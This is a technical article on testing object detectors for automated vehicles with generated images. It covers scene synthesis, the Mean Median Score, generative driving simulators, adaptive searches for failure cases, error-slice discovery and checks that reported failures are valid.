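The same researchers dealt with these limits in BEV2EGO, the 2024 method that produced the scenes with two cars. It is named for converting a bird's-eye view into the view from the vehicle under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle.

The tester begins with an overhead map of the scene, showing the road and each car's position and direction. In the main experiment, the program placed the first car at random and the second car near it. The second car's angle was within 20 degrees of the first's, though it sometimes faced the opposite way.

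A camera matrix then converts positions on the map into positions in the image. It has the form P = K(R | −RC), where K contains the focal length, R is the camera's rotation and C is its position. For a level camera with focal length *f*, a point X metres to the right, H metres below the camera and Z metres ahead appears at

x = fX / Z and y = fH / Z,

measured to the right of and down from the image centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide is 90 pixels across at 20 metres and 45 pixels at 40 metres. If the car is 3 metres to the right, its centre is 150 pixels from the middle of the image at 20 metres, but only 75 at 40.

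The cars are flat cut-outs, so the program must also work out which sides of each car the camera would see. A car that points straight ahead shows only its rear when it is directly in front of the camera. If it is 5 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead, it also shows part of its left side, as though it had turned by about 27 degrees. BEV2EGO calculates this apparent angle, and the rotation model from SCROD draws the car at that angle.

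Finally, an outpainting model generates the street around the cars. Boreiko and colleagues compared four such models on 120 scenes with nine images each. They measured whether the cars kept their outlines and colours, and used a model that answers questions about images to check for the road and the requested cars. The basic inpainting model often enlarged the cars or put them in impossible places. A ControlNet, an added network that lets a picture guide generation, followed a mask of the road but altered the cars. Combining the two gave the best results on outlines and the questions, and preserved the cars' pixels about as well as the basic model.

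For the main test, the researchers generated 1,200 scenes, also varying the type of car, the road and the background. They made nine images of each scene, or 10,800 in total. At SCROD's rate of 5 seconds per background, this would take one processor 15 hours, not counting the work on the cars. At the same rate, all 589,824 images in the eight-factor test plan would take 34 days.

### The Mean Median Score

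Boreiko and colleagues devised the Mean Median Score (MMS) to rate a detector on a scene across all nine images, so that one odd image does not decide the result. For one scene it is

MMS = (1/n_t) Σ_i [1 − median_j (max_k p(car | x_j, γ_i, b_k))].

Here x_j is the image from seed *j*, b_k is one of the detector's boxes, γ_i is one of n_t IoU thresholds and *p* is the probability that the detector gives to "car". At each threshold, the formula takes the highest probability in each image among the boxes that overlap the true region enough to meet the threshold. It then subtracts the median over the nine images from 1 and averages the results over the thresholds, so a higher score means worse detection. The researchers average the scores over all scenes, or over a group such as all scenes with a sports car.

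Suppose the nine probabilities at one threshold are 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.05 and 0, and that in the last two images the outpainting model has merged the car into a wall. The median is 0.80, which gives a score of 0.20. Using the mean, 0.65, would raise the score to 0.35, even though the detector did well on every good image. But the median can also hide real failures, because the detector could miss the car completely in four good images out of nine and the score would still depend only on the fifth-highest probability.

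The table compares the scores with average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Average precision on COCO (higher is better) | MMS at an IoU of 0.5 (lower is better) | MMS averaged over IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| FasterRCNN2 | 46.7 | 11.2 | 34.0 |
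| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |

YOLOv5x6 had the highest average precision but did much worse than FasterRCNN2 on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testers should not rely only on average-case metrics. Sports cars were the hardest type for every detector except YOLOv8n, which had slightly more trouble with Smart cars.

The MMS uses the detector's confidence directly, so a detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.7 scores 30. Average precision uses only the order of the confidences and would not penalise such a detector. FasterRCNN2 may therefore owe part of its lead to higher confidence scores, and the reversal does not show that YOLOv5x6 misses three times as many cars. To compare misses directly, a tester could count them at the threshold each detector would use in a vehicle.

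Image size may also affect the results. YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, while published examples of the generated scenes are 170 to 512 pixels wide. The MMS also counts a wrong class as a failure. In one of these examples, YOLOv5x6 labelled a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat, an error that might not stop a vehicle from braking.

The earlier SCROD tests, with single cars on plain backgrounds, gave the opposite result. YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7%, and FasterRCNN2 had 27%. Which detector looks safer therefore depends on the scenes and the measure, and neither result can replace a test under the vehicle's own operating conditions.

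### Inpainting objects into real streets

BEV2EGO generates almost the whole image, whereas inpainting an object into a photograph keeps the real street, light and clutter. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used inpainting to test open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever matches a text prompt such as "object on the street" rather than for a fixed list of classes. These detectors might therefore find hazards that no class list includes.

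The researchers used two inpainting procedures. The "hybrid-concept" procedure is designed to produce as much variety as possible. It uses 179 test images from LostAndFound, a dataset of photographs with small hazards on the road. Each image has exactly one annotated object of at least 3,000 pixels. The program draws up to four random nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and requests a hybrid of them. It marks an oval around the original object, cuts out a 512-by-512-pixel square, inpaints the oval and puts the square back. An earlier version that processed the whole image was slower and produced objects with unnaturally sharp edges. With 20 objects for each photograph, the procedure produced 3,580 images.

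The "single-concept" procedure produces more ordinary objects. The researchers asked ChatGPT for things that are unusual in street scenes and got mainly animals and household items. The program then replaced real objects on the road with these items in photographs from nuImages, a collection of driving images.

The model sometimes failed, either barely changing the background or removing the original object without adding a new one. If such an image stays in the test, its label marks an object that is not there, and every detector seems to miss it. The researchers therefore checked the images by hand and removed the failures, which left 3,539 hybrid images and 4,102 from nuImages. Even the successful single-concept objects were usually smaller than their boxes, so the researchers lowered the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.1.

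All the detectors missed some objects, and the wording of the text prompt made a large difference. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO, the best overall, missed 16% of the hybrid objects with the prompt "object" and 54% with "something on the street".

The detectors found every object in most of the photographed scenes but almost always missed the objects in others. The same scenes were difficult in four versions of the dataset, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. Each version had different objects, but they were in the same place in a given scene.

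Mütze and colleagues then varied where the objects appeared. For each of several photographs, they generated 2,000 images with random objects at random points on the road, and mapped where Grounding DINO missed them. The misses clustered. In scenes where Grounding DINO had overlooked nearly everything at the original spot, it reliably found objects elsewhere on the road. The clusters remained when they inpainted only robots into a nuImages scene. The researchers concluded that an object's position mattered more than what the object was.

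The blind spots were in different places for different scenes, texts and detectors, so "position" probably stands for something local, such as the background or the light at that spot. The method may also contribute. Every random object had a box of 100 by 130 pixels, whatever its distance, so in a real street an object filling that box would have to be twice as tall at 40 metres as at 20. And if the inpainting model tends to leave the road empty at certain points, the map shows a blind spot there too. The result is still useful for planning tests, because a tester who tries many kinds of object in one place could miss a weakness that moving one object around would reveal.

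### Generative driving simulators

Testers need video rather than single images to check whether a detector keeps missing an object as the car approaches it, and the scene must stay consistent from frame to frame. Since 2025, Waymo, Wayve and Nvidia have published generative models, often called world models, that produce such video.

Wayve's GAIA-2 generates up to five matching camera views. The tester can specify the car's speed and steering, the weather, the time of day, the country, the number of lanes and a 3D box for each road user. Wayve trained it on about 25 million two-second recordings, using 256 Nvidia H100 processors for the main training run. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2 (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). According to Wayve, GAIA-3 has cut the share of synthetic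 tests that have to be rejected to a fifth.

Nvidia's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams starts from the map and 3D boxes of a recorded drive. The program draws them as a simple video of lines and blocks, which a diffusion model turns into a realistic video. A language model rewrites the scene description for seven settings, such as fog, snow and night, without changing the layout. The boxes that guided the video also serve as its labels. Nvidia also trained a version that generates lidar data, in which rain reduces the number of returning laser pulses.

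Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the simulated car's route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or set the weather by describing it in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

In Nvidia's OmniDreams, driving software can steer through video as a model generates it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a closed-loop simulation, in which the driving software chooses an action, a simulator updates the vehicles' positions, the model generates the next few camera frames, and the software reacts to them. One Nvidia GB300 processor can generate 68 frames per second for a single camera, which is faster than real time. The four-camera version reaches 105 frames per second but needs 16 processors.

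The simulator takes the paths of other road users from a source prepared in advance, such as a recording. Newer models aim to make the traffic respond to the car. *BirdDreams* (Dobler, 2026) reports on one from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST in which other vehicles react to the car's manoeuvres. General world models are also advancing quickly. Google DeepMind released the successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as having more advanced physics and more natural human motion.

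All these models can produce videos that do not match their labels. Ren and colleagues list typical defects, including objects that disappear, distorted shapes and sudden jumps in time. If a generated pedestrian disappears for half a second, a detector that reports nothing is correct, but the test counts a run of missed detections because the labels still include the pedestrian. Waymo notes that the longer a simulation runs, the harder it is to keep the quality stable.

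Ren and colleagues automatically filter their videos with a model that can interpret video and looks for visible defects. They discarded 3% of the clips this way. The filter does not use the boxes, so it can detect that a pedestrian disappears halfway through, but not that the generator left one out from the start. Wayve's check for GAIA-2 addresses this problem more directly. It projects the 3D boxes into the generated video, uses a segmentation model to mark the vehicles and people there, and measures the overlap.

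GAIA-2 can also make the opposite error and add a vehicle that the tester did not request, because Wayve withheld some boxes during training so that the model would work with incomplete descriptions. If a detector reports the extra vehicle, the test would count that as a false detection. This is less serious in a test of missed detections, unless the extra vehicle hides the object under test.

There is no agreed way yet to decide whether such a simulator is good enough for safety tests. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses. In DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government, Wayve and the University of Warwick are working to validate models such as GAIA-3 for safety evaluation.

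## Searching for images the detector gets wrong

An adaptive search uses each test result to help choose the next image, whereas a covering array is complete before the first test.

Suppose a tester starts from a scene with an adult in light clothes at dusk, whom the detector finds with a confidence of 0.77. In the plan with eight factors at four levels, 24 other scenes differ from this one in a single factor. The tester generates them all, and dark clothing lowers the confidence most, to 0.61. The tester then varies the scene with dark clothing in the same way, and a background of trees lowers the confidence to 0.52. In a third round, hiding half of the person lowers it to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector misses the person. The search has found a miss that depends on three factors by generating at most 73 of the 65,536 scenes.

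Most search methods follow the same loop:

1. Generate an image, usually from a random starting point or a photograph.
2. Run the detector on it.
3. Score the result, for example by the detector's confidence in the object.
4. Use the score to change the scene or the generator's input.
5. Repeat until the detector misses the object or the budget runs out.

The score has to show progress before the first failure. In the example, a tester who recorded only "found" or "missed" would have seen 48 identical results in the first two rounds and had no reason to prefer dark clothing. Even with such a score, some weaknesses give little warning. For example, the classifier that mistook orange minivans for snowploughs almost never did so when the testers varied one attribute at a time.

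Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used near misses as their score. Their tool, Foresee, searches collision-free simulated drives for moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It then reruns those moments with small changes, such as a different steering angle for the other vehicle. This exposed 128.7% more failures than rerunning moments chosen at random. Foresee tests whole driving systems, but the same idea suits a detector, where a near miss is an object detected with confidence just above the threshold.

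### Four ways to steer the search

| Method | What it needs from the detector | How it chooses the next image | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | its internal weights | calculates which small change would increase the detector's error | can drift into unrealistic images |
| Evolutionary search | its output | recombines the most successful inputs and adds random changes | may need thousands of detector runs |
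| Reinforcement learning | its output | learns which sequences of disturbances lead to failure | long computing times |
| Language model | its output, summarised in words | proposes new conditions as text | no calculation of which change would make the scene harder |

An evolutionary search explores the generator's latent space, the set of possible lists of numbers that the generator can turn into images. The program starts with perhaps 100 lists, generates an image from each, and keeps the lists whose images the detector performed worst on. It makes new lists by combining parts of two kept lists and adding some random noise, then repeats the process for many generations.

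A language model can suggest conditions missing from the tester's list of factors, such as a person carrying a mattress. After each round, it receives a summary of which descriptions led to misses and proposes more. Its proposals are readable, which helps the tester describe the weakness later. But there are a great many possible descriptions, and *FailureAtlas* (2025), which searches for prompts that text-to-image models handle badly, notes that generating an image for each is slow.

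### Following the gradient

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the numbers that control the image would increase the detector's error fastest. The program calculates it by working backwards from the error, through the detector and then the generator, to those numbers. A search that uses gradients gets far more information from each run than one that uses only a single score.

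In an early example from 2020, *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele built a network that redraws one object in a photograph with a new appearance but the same pose. They used gradients to adjust the appearance so that it would mislead the detector YOLOv3. Without limits, the search often ran into the main danger of this approach, producing unrealistic images that misled the detector but were useless as tests.

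The remedy was to allow only mixtures of real appearances. To make a new cow, for example, the program blends the appearances of several real cows, and the search adjusts only how much each one contributes to each part. With this limit, ten gradient steps on a single object per image cut the detector's mean average precision from 81.2 to 62.4. Human judges accepted the label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real ones.

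Shetty and colleagues could also choose which kind of error to look for. Their score was

L = λL_obj + (1 − λ)L_cls,

where L_obj grows when the detector fails to register an object and L_cls grows when it gets the class wrong. At λ = 1 the search looks only for missed detections. On driving images, this setting also gave more realistic results, because changing the predicted class often required drastic changes to the object.

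### The MITRE pipeline

In a study led from the US research organisation MITRE, Zarei and colleagues kept the object the same and searched for surroundings in which the detector fails. They used photographs of a white car, a lorry and a drone.

1. A segmentation model marks the object's pixels. The program inverts this mask, so that it covers everything except the object.
2. An inpainting model, Stable Diffusion, fills the masked area with new surroundings from a text prompt, such as an autumn scene with fog.
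3. At each denoising step, the program runs the detector and adjusts the noise to increase its error.
4. The researchers alter some of the failing images, for example by changing the car's colour or turning them into video, to see whether the failure persists.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, writes a caption that suggests a cause.

The update in the third step is

ε_optimised = ε + α · (∂L_od/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂ε).

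Here ε is the noise, z_t is the partly denoised image at step *t*, and L_od is the detector's loss for its boxes and classes. The first derivative measures how the loss changes with the image, and the second measures how the image changes with the noise. The step size α controls how much the noise changes. For example, if one noise value is 0.20, the derivatives are 0.5 and 0.8, and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. The search changes the image to increase the loss and keeps the detector's weights fixed, unlike training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss.

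The 6.58% failure rate includes invented objects and wrong classes as well as missed objects. The study gives no failure rate for the same prompts without the gradient, so it is unclear how much the steering contributed. Fog, glare and snow might have caused many of these failures without steering.

The number of images behind the percentage is also uncertain. If the percentage refers to the 76 car images that the study compared with the original photograph, only five failed, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 3% to 15%. But the study also reports captions for 81 failing car images, which is more than 76. If those 81 were 6.58% of the total, the total was about 1,230 and the interval is roughly 5% to 8%. Zarei and colleagues do not explain how the two counts are related.

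This matters for their claim that the failing images are about as realistic as the others, which they base on finding no significant difference between the two groups in four measures of image similarity. With five images in one group and 71 in the other, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The failing images could therefore be noticeably less realistic without the test detecting it.

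The measures also have a problem that a larger sample would not solve. They compare each image with the original photograph, but the pipeline replaces everything around the car, so even a perfectly realistic new street would differ greatly from the original. One of the measures, structural similarity, gives identical images a score of 1, and the average here was only 0.23. A slightly blurred copy of the original would score much higher than a convincing new scene. The comparison therefore does not show whether the failing images are realistic, and people would have to judge that.

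The detector's lowest confidence in the correct car detection was 0.58, so the 76 images may not include a missed car. Any failures among them may have been detections of objects that weren't there or additional wrong labels.

The follow-up tests are more encouraging because, in the examples shown, the failures persisted when the researchers made the car red or blue, changed the season to winter, or generated videos, where they lasted across frames. These failures do not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, but all the variants came from the same generator and could share its defects.

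### HyNeA

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which steers the generator's processing instead of its noise. HyNeA first generates an ordinary image and runs the detector on it. It then attaches a trainable copy of part of the generator to the original, which stays fixed. The connections between them start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. HyNeA gradually adjusts the copy until the detector's output changes in the chosen way. It repeats this process from scratch for each test image.

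For a detector, the quantity to minimise is

L = ‖A − B‖ + (1/D) Σ_d CE(ŷ_d, t).

The first term is the pixel difference between the original image A and the new image B, which discourages large changes. The second term averages over the detector's D most confident detections (five in the experiments) and is small when their predicted classes ŷ_d match the wrong answer *t* that the tester wants to provoke. HyNeA calculates the gradient from the finished image back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

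Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two evolutionary methods. Mimicry mixes the latent numbers of two images from an older type of generator, and GIFTbench recombines and perturbs those of a diffusion model. All three methods had the same limit on detector or classifier runs. The researchers report that HyNeA found 20–100% more relevant failures in a comparable running time.

The test on driving scenes compared only HyNeA and GIFTbench, because Mimicry had no suitable generator. It used the detector YOLOv8 and 50 images from each method. HyNeA changed the class of all the top detections, while GIFTbench changed the class of 72%. HyNeA needed about 6 detector runs per image, compared with about 232 for GIFTbench. The difference in time was smaller, 113 seconds against 175, because each of HyNeA's gradient calculations is slow.

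These rates count every change in the detector's output, but the new output may not be wrong, since the object itself may have changed. The researchers asked 20 people to check whether the object had changed in images of everyday categories, such as pizza and teddy bears, that they had used to test classifiers.

| Method | Share of ratings that confirmed the original label | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
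|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 |

About 79% of the ratings for HyNeA images confirmed the label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench. If the ratings are typical, the same shares of each method's failures in this test were genuine. However, the raters saw only 20 HyNeA images and 4 from GIFTbench, and agreement between them was only fair. Nobody rated the driving scenes, so the YOLOv8 result has not been checked in this way.

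HyNeA also starts only from images in which the detector under test finds the requested class. This guards against images in which the generator left the object out, but it also removes images in which the object is present and the detector misses it. A tester looking for missed detections should keep the rejected images and check them for the object, since they may be the most valuable ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

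Gradient searches find images on which a detector fails, but a failure in a rare hailstorm matters less than one in ordinary rain. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and searched for the most probable encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision.

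The method treats the test as a game played over time. At each step, a reinforcement-learning program chooses a disturbance *a*, such as a gust of wind or a pattern of raindrops, and receives a reward. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, who adapted the method to perception, used these rewards:

- 0 when the system fails;
- log p(a) for each step before that, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance;
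- a large penalty, −α, if the test ends without a failure.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so an unlikely disturbance carries a larger penalty than a likely one. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. A sequence that reaches a failure through two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each has a probability of 0.01. One that needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 each has a probability of 0.125, so the program scores it higher even though it takes longer.

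Delecki and colleagues tested a lidar system with a detector, a tracker and a module that predicts where vehicles will go. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and uses most of its runs to explore promising branches, while still exploring some it has rarely tried.

In a demonstration with one car, the disturbance was the loss of lidar points, each with a probability of 0.1, so every additional lost point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that losing 15 points at a single moment turned the detector's estimate of the car's heading by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An attack that considered each moment separately removed 112 points and hid the car completely.

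The main experiment added simulated rain to 123 real driving scenes recorded in clear weather. A lost track, a position error of more than 2 metres or a badly wrong prediction counted as a failure. In heavy rain, the search found failures in 51.2% of the scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling with the same number of runs. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The search took 90 minutes per scene and random sampling took 60, so the advantage would probably be somewhat smaller with equal computing time.

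The attack that removed points found failures in even more scenes (69.1%), but it removed a far larger share of the points on the affected vehicles. Delecki and colleagues consider such disturbances unlikely in the real world, so a higher failure count can come from less relevant tests.

"Likely" here means only likely under the disturbance model. In this experiment, the program chose one of three rain rates, and the model gave the probability of each pattern of drops. The model did not include how often such rain falls where the car will drive, which the operational profile should cover.

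Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, can also search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that this method was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

### From single failures to a group

A list of images the detector gets wrong is hard to act on unless the developer knows what they have in common, for instance that the detector misses people in dark coats against trees. Researchers call a group of errors with shared features an error slice, and it corresponds to a systematic failure. Two papers presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 deal with making hard images and finding error slices.

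Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, present RiskyDiff, which generates single hard images for classifiers. It first trains a simple predictor on the classifier's past mistakes and uses it to select promising starting points. It then steers the generator towards a higher value of

S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ h(x̂) · y_text.

The first term is the classifier's loss on the image x̂ for the intended category *y*. The second measures how well the image matches the category's name according to CLIP. With the first term alone, the easiest way to make the classifier answer "tiger" when the intended category is "cat" may be to generate an image of a tiger, which the classifier would be labelling correctly.

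On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier ResNet-50 got 71.5% of RiskyDiff's images wrong, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier methods, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff. Some of the earlier methods' "cat" images no longer look like cats, so their error rates count some correct answers as errors. RiskyDiff's rate may too, because human judges did not count how many of its images still match their labels. The evidence that they match is example images and better results after retraining. Three other classifiers also got 39–43% of the images made for ResNet-50 wrong. The classifiers may share a weakness, but an image with the wrong label would also count as an error for every classifier that identified it correctly.

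The second paper, Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, searches an existing set of images for a slice. Its method, MCSD, gives each image *i* a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij,

with a limit on the total weight. Here l_i is the model's loss on the image, and q_ij is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* according to a pretrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours hard images and the second favours images that resemble each other.

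Suppose the slice is limited to three images and λ is 0.1. Three similar night scenes have losses of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and two unrelated images have losses of 1.0 and 0.9. The three highest losses add up to 2.7. The night scenes' losses add up to 2.2, but each scene has the other two as neighbours, which adds 0.1 × 6 and brings their score to 2.8. MCSD therefore selects the night scenes.

The researchers tried this on a YOLOv7 detector and BDD100K, a collection of driving images. For pedestrians, average precision was 53.8 in the slice MCSD found and 71.4 overall. The sample images from the slice were all night scenes, whereas images chosen only for their high loss had no obvious common feature. On a benchmark with known slices, MCSD did better than the three methods it was compared with, but only 47–61% of the ten images it ranked highest belonged to the right slice, so a slice found this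 way is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Neither paper generates a whole error slice, but a tester could use the first approach to produce failures and the second to group them.

Detectors raise a further difficulty because one image can contain several objects. In the street at dusk, the detector finds one adult and misses another in the same image, so a slice called "streets at dusk" does not identify the weakness. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most slice-discovery methods were developed for classifiers and are of limited use for detectors. A later version of this work, *GH-ESD* (2025), proposes explanations for the errors and checks these explanations against specific regions of the image using a vision-language model. It also introduces a benchmark of slices that experts marked object by object, based on real failures of several detectors.

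Automatic explanations also need checking. In the MITRE study, GPT-4o wrote a caption for each image using a heat map of the areas that influenced the detector. For car images without a failure, only 17% of the captions correctly suggested no failure. For images with missed cars, the captions identified 65% of the errors, but only 35% of the errors they suggested were real. A caption that attributes a failure to the background is therefore weak evidence that the background caused it.

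A tester with a generator can check an explanation by experiment. Zarei and colleagues observed that missed cars often appeared in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. To test whether fog causes the misses, a tester could generate 60 new foggy scenes and 60 clear ones with the same layouts. If the detector missed the car in 15 foggy scenes and 2 clear ones, fog would be a plausible cause. The new images must be generated without steering, because a steered search is designed to produce failures whether or not fog matters.

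The tester can then vary the fog, the car and the road to find the limits of the weakness. In a related approach, *HiBug2*, a tool presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, describes images by visual attributes, searches combinations of these attributes for error slices, and predicts further slices that the available test images do not cover.

### Why a search keeps finding the same weakness

In the opening example, the detector missed a half-hidden adult in dark clothes in front of trees. Of the 24 scenes one step away, 15 keep all three conditions and change something else, such as the weather. If the three conditions cause the miss, the search will probably record 15 more failures in the next round. The whole plan contains 1,024 scenes with these conditions, so a search could report hundreds of failures with the same cause.

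The usual score encourages a search to keep finding similar failures, because it rewards repeated errors as much as new ones. Making small changes to a failing image is also the easiest way to get another failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) found that ordinary adaptive stress testing tended to converge repeatedly on a single failure. When the researchers added a reward for sequences of events unlike the earlier ones, the search found more varied failures. They were testing driving decisions, but the same kind of reward can be added when testing detectors.

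It is hard to decide what counts as different. Weissl and colleagues use a pretrained network to convert the images into lists of features, then measure how widely the lists vary. On driving scenes, GIFTbench scored slightly higher than HyNeA (0.102 against 0.094). But they also observed that GIFTbench mainly degraded the whole image until the detector stopped working properly. Images can look very different and still expose only one weakness, in this case poor performance on damaged images.

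Varying the wrong factor causes a similar problem. In the street scenes of Mütze and colleagues, an object's position mattered more than its type, so a search rewarded for trying new objects could have collected thousands of varied pictures of the same failure.

Testers can spread the search by starting from many different scenes and limiting the number of runs from each. They can also exclude a weakness from the search once they have described it. MCSD does this by removing the first slice from the data and searching the rest for another. With a generator, the tester would exclude half-hidden people in dark clothes in front of trees and start again. If the description is too broad, such as "all people in dark clothes", the exclusion may hide a second weakness, so testers should exclude only the conditions that the follow-up images have confirmed.

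## Checking that a found failure is a fair one

These searches return images where the detector's output disagrees with the label, but sometimes the label is wrong. A failure is valid if the input is correctly labelled, plausible and within the operating conditions.

Suppose a tester asks a generator for a child at the kerb at dusk, and the detector reports no child. The generator may have caused this in one of four ways:

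- It left the child out, so the labelled box contains only pavement.
- It drew something else, such as a bollard. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a house number 5 that a test generator altered until people read it as a 1.
- It drew something impossible, such as a child floating above the kerb, or the cars on top of trees that Boreiko and colleagues found in some generated scenes.
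- It drew the child but left artefacts. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, point out that merely passing a photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder can change colours, lettering or the number of objects.

A detector that reports no child in a synthesised image is right if the child is missing or has been turned into a bollard. If the child is still there but the scene is impossible or damaged, the detector has made an error, though one that may never occur on a road.

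### Why a search collects the generator's mistakes

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a typical search score. For an image x it is

f(x) = p_expected(x) − max p_other(x),

the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The search lowers f until it becomes negative. A teddy bear might start at 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and end at 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. The score is the same whether the classifier has stopped recognising a bear or the generator has stopped drawing one. For a detector, leaving the child out is an ideal result, because it brings the confidence in the child to zero.

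Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people online to check the results. Two people looked at each image and chose what it showed, or said it showed nothing of the required kind. The table gives the results for diffusion models when the search changed the images in small steps.

| Task | Apparent failures | Confirmed as the required kind of image | Original label kept | Share of apparent failures with the label kept |
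|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

One likely reason for the losses is that the researchers lowered guidance from 3.5 to 1.4 during the search, which ties the image less closely to the prompt. On house numbers, larger steps raised the number of apparent failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number that kept their label from 15 to 4. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, larger steps raised the number that kept their label from 29 to 37.

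Riccio and Tonella had earlier compared five older test generators in the same way, with 220 people. On average, people recognised 81% of the house-number images as house numbers, but only 38% of those kept their label, so an image can be recognisable and still be useless as a test. For one generator, Sinvad, 90% of the images were recognisable as house numbers, but only 9% of those kept their label.

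These figures vary too much between tasks and generators for a tester to use a rate from another study. They also all come from classifiers, so they don't give the rate for a detector in street scenes.

### How a few bad images can spoil half the results

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images and the test reports 200 failures. If the generator left the object out of 1% of the images and the test counts each of these as a miss, 100 of the 200 failures are false. The detector really missed the object in 100 of the 9,900 correctly labelled images, so its miss rate is about 1%, not 2%.

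The share of reported failures that are false is mN/F, where N is the number of images, m is the fraction of images that the test wrongly counts as failures, and F is the number of reported failures. A better detector makes F smaller but leaves mN unchanged, so the false share rises. If the test reports 100 false failures and a repair cuts the real misses from 100 to 20, the test still reports 120 failures, and the false share rises from 50% to 83%. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which failures found on a high-quality system were more likely to be invalid than those found on a poor one, which fits this pattern.

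A rate of 1% is realistic for images made without steering, since Mütze and colleagues removed 1.1% of their hybrid images by hand. A search that rewards missing objects could have a much higher rate.

The tester can remove the false failures by checking only the 200 reported ones. Checking a sample of the other 9,800 is also worthwhile, because some passes are unfair too. If the plan called for a half-hidden child and the generator drew one in full view, detecting that child is no evidence that the detector can find half-hidden children.

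### Confirming that the object is there

The easiest check is to run another model on the image, as Boreiko and colleagues did. A segmentation model can confirm an object's outline but not what the object is. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can also check what the object is.

Duan and colleagues use such a model as a judge in VLTest, which tests other vision-language models. The judge first checks whether the altered input still has the original answer, without access to the tested model's output, so the output cannot influence this check. It then checks whether the output is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that VLTest reported. The human check covered only reported failures, so it does not measure how many real failures the judge rejected.

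Judges of this kind make the same sorts of mistake as detectors. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) warn that vision-language models can miss objects in traffic or report ones that aren't there, and that using one model to check another repeats the problem. They recommend measuring a model's errors before using it, and compared three models with hand-made labels for 1,000 street images, all taken in daytime. A tester can choose a checker in the same way, but the labelled images should include the hard conditions.

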